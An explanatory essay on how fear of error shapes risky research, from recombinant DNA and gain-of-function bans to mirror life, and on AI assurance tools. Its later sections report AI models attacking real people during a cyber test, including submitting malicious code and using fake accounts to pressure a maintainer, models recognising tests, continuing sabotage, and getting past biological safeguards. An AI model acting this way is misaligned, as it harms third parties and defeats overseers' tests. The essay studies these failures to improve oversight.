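Most assessments from 2025 and 2026 concern skill. In April 2025 researchers led by SecureBio, an American non-profit, published a test of practical problem-solving in virus laboratories. Expert virologists correctly answered about 22% of the questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model answered about 44%. That December the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that the best models gave better advice than scientists with doctorates on failed laboratory experiments.

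In May 2025 Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with only basic technical training to make biological weapons. In one of the company's trials, people who used the model wrote plans that scored about two and a half times as high as those of people who had only the internet. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July with its ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026 by a panel of experts backed by some thirty governments, noted that several developers had added safeguards for the same reason.

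Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting harmless laboratory tasks, some using AI and the others only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain, although the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, writing for RAND in 2025, had argued that developers' assessments exaggerate how much a beginner depends on experience that no text can convey. The trial is evidence against their argument for the models of mid-2025, but only weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable.

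A model's mistakes also hinder beginners who try to make biological weapons, because beginners cannot easily tell good advice from bad. A developer who makes a model more accurate for medical researchers also makes it more useful to everyone else who can get an answer from it, so improving its reliability makes those users more capable.

Developers therefore try to control who gets the answers. They train models to refuse dangerous requests and run separate programs, called classifiers, that block questions and answers related to biological weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic also monitor for misuse, ban offending accounts and make some exceptions for vetted scientists. The UK institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, but the work was getting harder. Its experts needed about ten minutes to defeat the biological safeguards of one model and more than seven hours for another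 released six months later.

Such checks do not work on open-weight models, because anyone can download and alter them. The institute and the research group EleutherAI instead tried leaving hazardous biology out of the training data, and in 2025 they reported that the resulting models were hard to retrain in it. Governments can also add safeguards outside the model. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for federally funded institutions to buy synthetic genetic material only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers.

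### AI that adds predictability

The predictability of a weapon's effects has had less attention, partly because improving it would help experts more than novices. Anthropic's 2025 policy came close to addressing it by setting a higher threshold for models that could substantially help a state weapons programme with expert staff. Such a programme might use AI to forecast how far a weapon's effects would spread, and a government that trusted the forecast would no longer have Nixon's stated reason for renouncing biological weapons.

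The trust could easily be misplaced, because nobody can fully test a forecast of this kind without carrying out the attack. AI could therefore remove the fear of error while the danger remained. A model that was wrong about the spread of a disease could do far more harm than the wrong forecast for Castle Bravo.

The American record suggests that predictability alone would not lead many nuclear powers to want biological weapons, because they have little use for them. A government without nuclear weapons is more likely to want them, because a cheap weapon with confined effects might substitute for nuclear weapons. The National Security Council's staff believed in 1969 that virtually any industrial country could produce biological agents, so most such governments probably have some other reason for abstaining than lack of skill. Some may fear losing control of a disease. Others may abstain because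 of the treaty, moral revulsion or the lack of an enemy that would justify the expense, and better forecasts would not change their minds.

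## Gene splicing, gain-of-function research and mirror life

Fear of error is easier to identify in civilian biology than in weapons programmes, because the biologists usually had the skill, the money and the wish to carry on. In 1974 a group of biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined genes from different species. Since 2012, researchers and the US government have repeatedly stopped and restarted gain-of-function research that could make germs more dangerous. In 2024, 38 scientists warned against building mirror life, a kind of organism that does not yet exist. Better containment, the barriers that keep organisms inside the laboratory, ended the 1970s halt. It has not settled the dispute over dangerous germs, and the scientists who gave the 2024 warning said in advance that containment would not satisfy them.

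### Recombinant DNA

*Recombinant DNA* is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in rodents. Other biologists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment.

Within two years, new methods had brought such experiments within reach of many laboratories. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* points out that most of the people doing them were biochemists, who had less experience than microbiologists in managing biological risks. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* and two other journals. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that they asked scientists to voluntarily defer two types of experiment: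 giving bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have, and linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy. They also called for a meeting to discuss the risks.

The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered the technique and had strong reasons to keep using it. As far as anyone knows, laboratories around the world complied.

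About 150 people, mostly biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground*, they discussed under what conditions the research should proceed, no longer whether it should, though some scientists who were not there disagreed with that aim. But nobody could measure the danger without doing some of the experiments. *Trust in Science* quotes one participant, Philippe Kourilsky, asking how anyone could determine the reality "without taking a minimum of risk". Containment allowed scientists to assume that an experiment was dangerous, do it behind barriers to match, and remove the barriers if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

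The participants agreed that scientists should plan containment as part of each experiment, and that its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They set out four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to a sealed laboratory. *CRISPR as agent* considers these levels the meeting's most significant outcome. The participants also recommended biological containment, which means using organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on this agreement. For some of the riskier experiments, it required bacteria of which no more than one in 100 million would survive under natural conditions.

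Physical and biological barriers fail for different reasons, since a torn glove does not make a weakened bacterium better able to survive outside the lab. Multiplying their failure rates is therefore more reasonable than multiplying those of two barriers in the same bomb, which a single fire could disable together.

NIH allowed some experiments only in weakened bacteria that did not yet exist. Scientists had to wait until Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, produced a suitable strain in 1976. These projects were marginal in the strict sense, because the researchers lacked only a reliability tool and went ahead when they got one.

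The first estimates of risk were largely guesses. According to *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms*, the Asilomar participants expected this and meant to revise the containment levels as they learned more. Sorting experiments into categories also changed what people argued about. *Are null segregants new combinations of heritable material* observes that disputes sometimes moved to whether the precautions were proportionate, and later to whether they were affordable or convenient. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council stopped the riskier experiments for several months in 1976, but a panel of residents studied them and recommended letting them proceed with slightly stricter precautions than NIH required.

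### How the fear faded

In 1977 specialists meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that scientists were very unlikely to accidentally turn the standard laboratory strain of gut bacteria into a germ that could cause an epidemic. Two NIH scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, then tested a version of Berg's original worry in a maximum-containment laboratory. They found that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. NIH began to relax its guidelines at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only basic precautions. In August 2026 NIH proposed to replace the guidelines. *Request for Comment* (2026) describes a policy that would cover all biohazards, including natural germs, while "removing red tape for low-risk research".

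Berg wrote in 2008 that researchers had done countless experiments with recombinant DNA since Asilomar without, as far as he knew, any harm to public health. A statistical rule of thumb is that if something has never happened in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its chance per trial is below about 3/n. A million experiments without an epidemic would put the chance of causing one below about three in a million per experiment. But this limit applies only to experiments like those in the record, so it can't be used to estimate the risk of making a flu virus more contagious.

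The original fear was probably exaggerated, at least for the experiments people went on to do. The good record is weak evidence that containment prevented disasters, because laboratories relaxed it and disasters still did not happen. But containment let scientists find out that the danger was small. James Watson, who had signed the letter, soon regretted it, but he could not have known in 1974 how things would turn out, and a delay of a year or two was a small sacrifice for finding out.

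Lifting the pause also greatly benefited people outside the field. By 1982 doctors could prescribe human insulin made by gene-spliced bacteria. But containment did not address intended harm. The organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons off the agenda, and the Soviet weapons programme later used the same techniques.

### The bird flu pause and the accidents of 2014

*Gain-of-function research* here means experiments that scientists expect to make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The researchers wanted to learn whether the virus could start a pandemic, and hoped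 the answer would help with surveillance and vaccines.

In January 2012, after a public outcry, 39 flu researchers including Fouchier and Kawaoka announced a 60-day pause in their research, which they extended to a year. Most of the fear came from people outside the group, and the researchers said they needed time to explain the benefits of the work and their precautions. They ended the pause in January 2013, arguing that the benefits outweighed the risks and that several governments had now reviewed their rules. Their decision was not based on any new safety device.

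Fear of accidents prompted the American government's pause. In June 2014 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency, may have exposed dozens of colleagues to anthrax by sending bacteria they wrongly believed dead to laboratories without the right protection. Officials then disclosed that another of the agency's laboratories had shipped a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1, and that old vials of smallpox had turned up in a storeroom on the NIH campus. On 17 October the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases.

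Nobody fell ill in these accidents, and none of them involved gain-of-function research. But they happened at some of the best-regarded laboratories in the country, and thicker walls would not have prevented them, because people carried the germs out or forgot them, not knowing what they had. In 2004 SARS had escaped from a Beijing laboratory in much the same way, after staff handled virus they thought they had killed. The escape led to nine cases and one death.

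### How often a laboratory might start a pandemic

In December 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby published an estimate in the journal *mBio*. Their reasoning comes down to one multiplication:

chance of a pandemic = chance that a worker catches the virus × chance that the infection spreads widely.

For the first factor, they used federal records from laboratories at the second-highest containment level, where workers had caught four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year. For the second, they used roughly 5% to 60%, based on models of how flu spreads. Multiplying the two gives about a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does the work. A pandemic might kill between 20 million and 1.4 billion people, so the expected toll is 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

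Fouchier replied that records from other laboratories working on other germs were a poor guide to the risk at his own. His staff were vaccinated, had access to antiviral drugs and handled the virus inside sealed cabinets. He multiplied the effects of these safeguards together and estimated that the virus would escape less than once in 33 billion years.

The estimates differ by a factor of millions. Lipsitch and Inglesby may well have been too pessimistic about a laboratory as careful as Fouchier's, but his figure is much harder to believe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg proposed a formula for calculations that may contain a mistake, and it shows that even a small chance of one raises the total risk far above his figure. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that Fouchier overlooked something important, and that if he did, the true risk is one in 10,000 a year. The total is then about one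 in ten million a year, thousands of times his figure. Such a calculation leaves out accidents like those of 2014.

NIH commissioned a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research. The assessment, finished in 2016, ran to more than a thousand pages but did not establish how often accidents happen, because Gryphon found too little data on human error in laboratories. Gryphon instead mostly compared the risk of working on altered viruses with the risk of working on natural ones. By that measure, only some gain-of-function experiments added much danger. A funder can use the comparison to rank experiments, but not to decide whether the riskiest are safe enough to do.

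### From review to prohibition

The government ended the funding pause in December 2017 without an agreed accident rate. In its place, the health department set up a panel to review proposed experiments that might create a germ capable of causing a pandemic. The panel reviewed only a few projects in its first years. In 2023 GAO, the congressional auditor, complained that the department had not clearly explained which research the funding agencies should refer for review.

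A broader policy followed in 2024. COGR, an association of American research universities, said the policy "vastly expands" the number of agents and types of experiment that institutions must review. The policy took effect on 6 May 2025, one day after President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. NIH then paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. The order gave officials 120 days to write a replacement, but they missed the deadline by more than ten months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

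| Date | Measure | What a researcher needed in order to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | Flu researchers' voluntary pause | An end to the pause, which the researchers declared themselves |
| October 2014 | US funding pause | An exemption from NIH |
| December 2017 | Health department review | Evidence that the benefits justified the risks, that no safer method would do, and that the laboratory could do the work safely |
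| May 2025 | Executive order suspending funding | A finding that the project was not dangerous gain-of-function research |
| July 2026 | Federal funding ban | Approval of a design that avoids the forbidden outcomes |

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, forbids federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a germ more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, and bringing back an extinct one. Unlike earlier policies, it applies to any germ, not only those on a list. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called it the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research.

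An experiment that only might produce one of the forbidden outcomes goes to a new independent board, and the researcher must submit a risk mitigation plan. At Asilomar, such a plan would have described barriers good enough to permit the experiment. Under the new policy, it is "not a plan on how to allow for the performance" of forbidden research. The researcher must redesign the experiment to avoid the forbidden outcome, even if a safer laboratory is available.

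The ban does not cover work done purely on computers, such as designing a germ without making it, unless a foreign person or body on a government list of concern takes part. It also does not cover privately funded work, although institutions that receive federal funds must report privately funded work of this kind to the government. Stopping that work would take a new law. Officials are also asked in a footnote to weigh possible medical benefits, which leaves some room for judgement about what is forbidden.

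Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, said in the Huxiu article that the policy could prove either too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was intended to discourage all research on infectious disease. The 2025 pause gives her complaint some weight because it included research on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology would rather keep to the approach of the 1970s. He said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in "facilities and training" instead of prohibiting research.

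The 2025 suspension was still in force in mid-November 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the suspension will end once the board exists and the agencies have issued their guidance. Projects flagged as potentially dangerous can then go through the new review. The guidance was due on 17 November. The list of rule changes for researchers in Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* had entries up to 16 November but did not yet include any guidance from NIH.

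### Whether safer laboratories invite riskier work

After someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001, the US government paid for many new high-containment laboratories. GAO warned in 2009 that no agency knew how many the country had, and that the overall risk grew with their number. By 2023, the researchers Filippa Lentzos and Gregory Koblentz had counted 51 laboratories at the highest containment level operating around the world, and another 18 under construction or planned.

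Critics argue that high-containment laboratories attract dangerous projects. The laboratories are expensive to run, so their owners look for work that needs them, and a funder who would refuse to support an experiment on an open bench may approve it in a sealed room. Asilomar's rule of matching containment to risk is meant to allow such approvals, but the riskier work can outweigh the added safety. This was not a realistic prospect with safer nuclear bombs, because commanders would have had to crash a thousand times as many of them to restore the old danger, whereas a laboratory can restore it by switching to a more dangerous germ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a better laboratory makes an escape ten times less likely, but its staff take up a virus whose escape would kill a hundred times as many people. The expected number of deaths would rise tenfold.

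Supporters of high containment reply that the work would otherwise happen in worse laboratories. This is plainly true of some work. Doctors have to test samples during an Ebola outbreak whatever laboratories they have, so safer ones save lives. The reply also fits what happened in Wuhan, where the Chinese institute that studied bat coronaviruses had a laboratory of the highest containment level. Its leading researcher, Shi Zhengli, told *Science* in 2020 that her group did its coronavirus work at the two middle levels, which Chinese rules allowed, so the top-level laboratory cannot have made that work possible. Nobody has established whether the work had anything to do with the Covid-19 pandemic.

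The reply is weaker for experiments that make a germ more dangerous than anything in nature. Only a few well-funded teams do them, usually with public money, and funders would stop many of them if they refused to pay without excellent containment. A better laboratory could well allow those projects to go ahead.

### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Natural organisms build their proteins and DNA from one form of each. *Mirror life*, which remains hypothetical, would be built from the opposite forms. Ireland (2026) explains in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that the idea grew out of research on individual mirror molecules, which might lead to better medicines.

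In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. Some of them had been working towards one, including Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, who gave up the work. Fear of error stopped people who had a real interest in the project, though they still lacked the skill to finish it.

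They worried that the immune system, which recognises many germs by the shapes of their molecules, might largely fail to notice mirror ones. The viruses and microbes that keep natural bacteria in check probably could not attack mirror bacteria either. A mirror bacterium that found enough food outdoors might spread through soil and water and infect people, animals and plants, with little to stop it. The scientists admitted that much of this was uncertain, but they had looked for a reason to dismiss the danger and found none.

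They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that the danger was not extraordinary. People running sealed labs make mistakes, and a built-in weakness might fail or somebody could remove it on purpose. Once one team had shown how to make a weakened mirror bacterium, another could use the same knowledge to make a robust one. Curtiss's weakened bacteria had not raised this problem, because hardy versions of the same species were already widespread.

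When a containment failure would be permanent, the risk that builds up over time also matters. If each laboratory had a one-in-a-million chance of an escape every year, the chance of at least one escape from a hundred laboratories over fifty years would be about one in 200. Few people would accept those odds if an escape could destroy much of life on Earth, and nobody could show that the true annual risk for each laboratory was that low to begin with.

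John Glass, one of the 38, told *Nature* in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" mirror life is a very bad idea. Researchers agree less on what to do now. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, compared a ban to outlawing the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, argued that worries about an organism that is still a distant prospect should not hold up useful chemistry. Both objections concern how early to stop research that could lead to a mirror bacterium, not whether to build one. The timing matters because the same research may lead to medicines.

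Scientists discussed that question in February 2025 at a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, then in Paris in June and Manchester in September. An advisory committee of UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, recommended a worldwide moratorium the same year. In a six-word footnote, the American policy of July 2026 added mirror organisms to the research that federal money may not support. According to Huxiu, no government had passed a law against the research, and scientists still disagreed about whether to ban it at this stage.

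*Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, November 2026) describes a possible way to detect mirror life. A detector might help inspectors enforce a ban or give early warning of an escape. But it would be a poor reason to allow work on mirror life, because finding a mirror bacterium in a river would not give us a way to remove it.

### When a tool can lift a pause

Scientists could lift the recombinant DNA pause because the danger could be studied in small steps. They began with weak bacteria and strong containment, tested the worst case they could think of on mice, and gradually relaxed the rules as nothing went wrong. An early mistake would most likely have infected a few people at worst and taught other scientists to be more careful.

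A mirror bacterium does not allow this approach, because there might be no chance to correct the first serious mistake. A tool that could predict well enough to show that the organism would be harmless could lift that pause. Researchers can collect some of the evidence safely, for instance by studying how immune systems respond to nonliving mirror molecules. They also have little reason to hurry, because chemists can make mirror molecules for medicines without a living mirror cell.

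It is harder to say whether reliability tools would enable gain-of-function research. Nobody can ethically test whether an altered flu virus spreads between people, so a mistake about that could kill millions. But laboratories make small mistakes all the time, and a good record of them would narrow the gap between Fouchier's estimate and Lipsitch's. American rules have required laboratories to report only some of these mistakes. Current reporting duties cover accidents with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, and proposed ones would extend to natural germs and to every incident in the two highest levels of containment (NIH, 2026). The proposal was still under consideration in November 2026. A reliable accident rate might persuade a funder to allow some of the work, or it might be closer to Lipsitch's figure and justify the ban.

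## What AI reliability tools can show, and how developers use them

AI developers have no dependable accident rate either. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and the agents that carry out tasks on a computer, consists of billions of numbers set automatically during training. Developers don't write its behaviour line by line, so they can't look up what it will do in a new situation. They rely on four kinds of tool instead.

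| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | The model's internal activity | A partial account of the concepts behind an answer | Most of the model stays unexplained |
| Behavioural testing | Sample tasks | A failure rate on those tasks | Real use differs from the tests, or the model recognises a test |
| Capability forecasting | Results from earlier or smaller models | A prediction about the next model | The trend changes |
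| Formal verification | A program and an exact statement of what it must do | A proof that it always does so | The statement leaves out some kind of harm |

### Looking inside a model

Researchers use *interpretability* methods to try to work out from a model's internal workings what it represents and why it acts as it does. The main obstacle is that a model has more concepts than artificial neurons, so most neurons take part in many unrelated concepts. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, describes how researchers got round this with a technique called a sparse autoencoder. The technique finds combinations of neurons, called *features*, that each match a single recognisable idea, such as hesitation or the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model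 might contain a billion concepts or more, which would mean that researchers had found about 3% at most.

Researchers can also trace how features activate one another. If a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with "capital" activates one for Austin. Researchers can check such an account by changing a feature's strength and seeing how the output changes. When Anthropic amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Tracing is laborious, though, and when Anthropic published the method in March 2025, it gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers had tried.

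That month Anthropic also published an exercise in which one group trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and four other teams tried to work out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had the model's training data and its *weights*, the numbers that define it, and they succeeded, some with the help of interpretability. The fourth team could only converse with the model, and failed. But Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in the same month that sparse autoencoders were worse than a much simpler method at recognising harmful requests, and it made them a lower priority.

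Interpretability is better at confirming a suspicion about a model than at ruling one out. When researchers find a feature and test it by intervening on it, they get good evidence of what the model uses it for. But while most features remain unknown, failing to find one for deceit is weak evidence that the model is honest.

### Counting failures

Behavioural testing needs no theory of the model's insides. Suppose a model fails with probability f on each independent trial. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is then (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest f that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies

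(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05,

and for small f the solution is close to ln 20 ÷ n, or about 3/n. This is where the rule of thumb for gene-splicing experiments comes from. A thousand clean trials show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials, and a single failure along the way raises the requirement to about 4.7 million.

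Three million trials at one a minute would take nearly six years, but a hundred copies of a model could finish them in three weeks. Software developers can therefore often run that many trials. The trials must also be independent and drawn from the conditions of use, which is harder to achieve. Running one task a thousand times does not provide a thousand trials of the work a customer will want done.

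War breaks this condition badly. Nobody can draw a random sample from a war that has not happened, and an enemy will jam sensors, disguise targets and repeat whatever works. A trick that fools one copy of a model is likely to fool them all, so failures that seemed independent in testing may arrive together. Suppose an opponent chooses a share q of the inputs and makes the model fail on a fraction a of them. The failure rate in use is

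(1 − q) × f + q × a.

If f is one in a million, q is one in a thousand and a is one half, the model fails about 500 times in a million. The three million clean trials were accurate for ordinary inputs, but failures on those inputs contribute almost nothing to the total.

Testers can attack safeguards themselves. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system that looks for ways past its biological weapons filters, and compared it with outsiders who had tried to do so for rewards between April and September 2026. Anthropic concluded that the system had met the goal of at least matching them. Such a test shows how well the filters hold up against the people and programs that attacked them, but not how often they would fail against a more skilled attacker.

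### When the model recognises the test

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well several models could break into a simulated computer network. It deliberately left them connected to the internet, with some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs, the model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reported in October that the attempt had done no real-world harm.

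In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in a simulation to find out why it happened. They stopped the model just before the attack and edited its summary of the work so far, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After 16 edits, Mythos 5 would usually answer, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

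Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where they answered that an attack would do harm, although for three of the six this mismatch was clear only with some wordings of the question. Asking a model what it would do is therefore a poor substitute for observing its behavior. Reading its written reasoning also has limits. Mythos 5 often justified the attack with bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated, and an automated monitor that accepted them would not have flagged the attack.

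The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, each with a permitted target and a tempting outsider.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
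| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Of the two clean records at the bottom, GPT-5.5's is weaker evidence, because the model mostly held back when the attack looked too difficult. A more capable model with the same inclinations might have carried out the attack. Even if each scenario counts as an independent trial, no failures in 100 only puts the failure rate below about 3%.

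The newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra usually concluded that its tool results were fake, so it might have attacked less often if it had believed them.

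If a model recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those, only 300,000 of three million clean trials count as evidence, and the bound from the 3/n rule rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. The problem is worse if the model recognises precisely the scenarios that offer a chance to do serious harm, which tend to look the most contrived.

One remedy is to make the tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that models could not reliably tell from real use. In other AISI tests, models took over work in which sabotage was already under way. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases and Opus 4.7 in none, but warned that the tests covered few kinds of misbehaviour.

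Another remedy is to search records of work that models have already done. After its own incidents, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first filter had flagged for signs of internet access. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and nothing else as serious. Searching past records avoids the need for staged scenarios, but it finds only problems that the reviewing model can detect.

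### Forecasting the next model

Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a developer deciding whether to train one depends on forecasts. The amount of computing used in training is quite a good predictor of how accurately a language model will guess the next word of a text, but a much weaker one of whether the model will be able to plan a cyberattack.

Forecasters therefore also extend trends in test results. In March 2025 METR, an American research group, estimated that the length of software tasks the best models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster towards the end. Over two years, doubling every seven months multiplies the length by about 11, and doubling every four months by 64. Forecasters who disagree modestly about the trend therefore disagree much more about which safeguards the next model needs.

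Forecasts can also trigger safety rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls for extra precautions if the company observes AI doubling the pace of AI progress or expects it to. In the policy's example, computing and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall, so two years' progress in one year would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In November 2026 Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on expectation rather than observation. If the rule had required observation, it would have taken effect later, perhaps too late for the models it was meant to cover.

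### Proof

Formal verification can prove that a program never does a certain thing, whatever its input, if someone can state that thing exactly. No amount of testing can prove this. In 2017 researchers proved some properties of small neural networks, with 300 units each, that were designed to keep drones from colliding. Nobody can do the same for a model with billions of parameters, or state "does no harm" in a form that a proof could use.

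Engineers can, however, limit the ways an unproven model can do damage by putting a component with provable properties around it, though this doesn't make the model itself more trustworthy. In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented CaMeL, a system that controls what an AI agent may do with data from untrusted sources, so that hidden instructions in an email cannot make the agent send a file to a stranger. With this guarantee, the agent completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% without it.

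The guarantee also depends on people setting up the system correctly, because a proof that the barrier's software works doesn't help if nobody switches the barrier on. In the four incidents Anthropic found, the testers had told Claude it was working in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

### Assurance as permission

*Assurance* is evidence strong enough to justify relying on a system in a stated use. It works as permission when it persuades someone to go ahead with a use they had been holding back from. In a 2025 essay, Amodei predicted that interpretability would have this effect. He argued that companies keep AI out of many financial and safety-critical uses because they cannot set limits on its errors, and a few errors could be very harmful. He added that Anthropic would try to make interpretability a commercial advantage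 in industries that value explanations.

One of his examples, mortgage lending, is not quite about fear of error. Lenders cannot use an opaque model to assess mortgages where the law requires them to explain their decisions, even if the model makes no errors. Such laws exist largely so that applicants can challenge unfair treatment. His other examples are about fear of error, and most of the uses he had in mind would probably benefit the public, as the power station did in the earlier example.

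The Federation of American Scientists' memo also covers military and intelligence uses. It recommends that the government make interpretability a research priority, sign research agreements with companies and laboratories to fix weaknesses in high-stakes systems, and favour interpretable AI when it buys. Officials would count a system's opacity as part of its cost. In the builder's rule, that adds an estimate of p × L to the price, so a more transparent system could win a contract over an opaque one. The memo acknowledges that some people are sceptical of interpretability and that the government needs other safety measures too. It does not discuss whether any of the uses would be harmful if the system worked perfectly.

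Opacity may deter people from using AI less than either author supposed. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, has since agreed to give its more than 276,000 employees access to Claude (Anthropic, 2026), although nobody can yet explain in detail how the model reaches its answers. Accountants can check its work before a client sees it, and much office work may need no other assurance. Opacity should be a stronger deterrent where nobody has time to check, and Anthropic gave unreliability as one reason for refusing to supply fully autonomous weapons.

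### How release policies use the tools

Some developers' policies explicitly allow work on models with dangerous capabilities to continue if safeguards are in place. In 2023 Anthropic published a plan to require stricter safeguards for any model that crossed a threshold, such as the ability to help make biological weapons, and to pause if it couldn't put them in place. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026. OpenAI's 2025 version requires safeguards before the release of a model with "high" capability in a dangerous field, and also during development if the capability is "critical". Google DeepMind also sets capability levels that call for stronger protection.

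A company that keeps to such a policy will hold certain models back until a tool is ready, which makes those models marginal projects in advance. Anthropic says its policy spurred it to build the stricter filters it released with Claude Opus 4. It is less certain that Anthropic would have held the model back without them. Williams and Freund had thought it unlikely that the company would ever pause, and the policy contained a clause that let it relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

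Interpretability became part of release decisions in September 2025, when Anthropic used it in the pre-release safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed internal features linked to that recognition, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This exposed a weakness in the behavioural tests that more tests of the same kind might have missed. Anthropic's current policy includes a plan to make interpretability a meaningful part of regular alignment assessments, and Amodei's target in 2025 was for it to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

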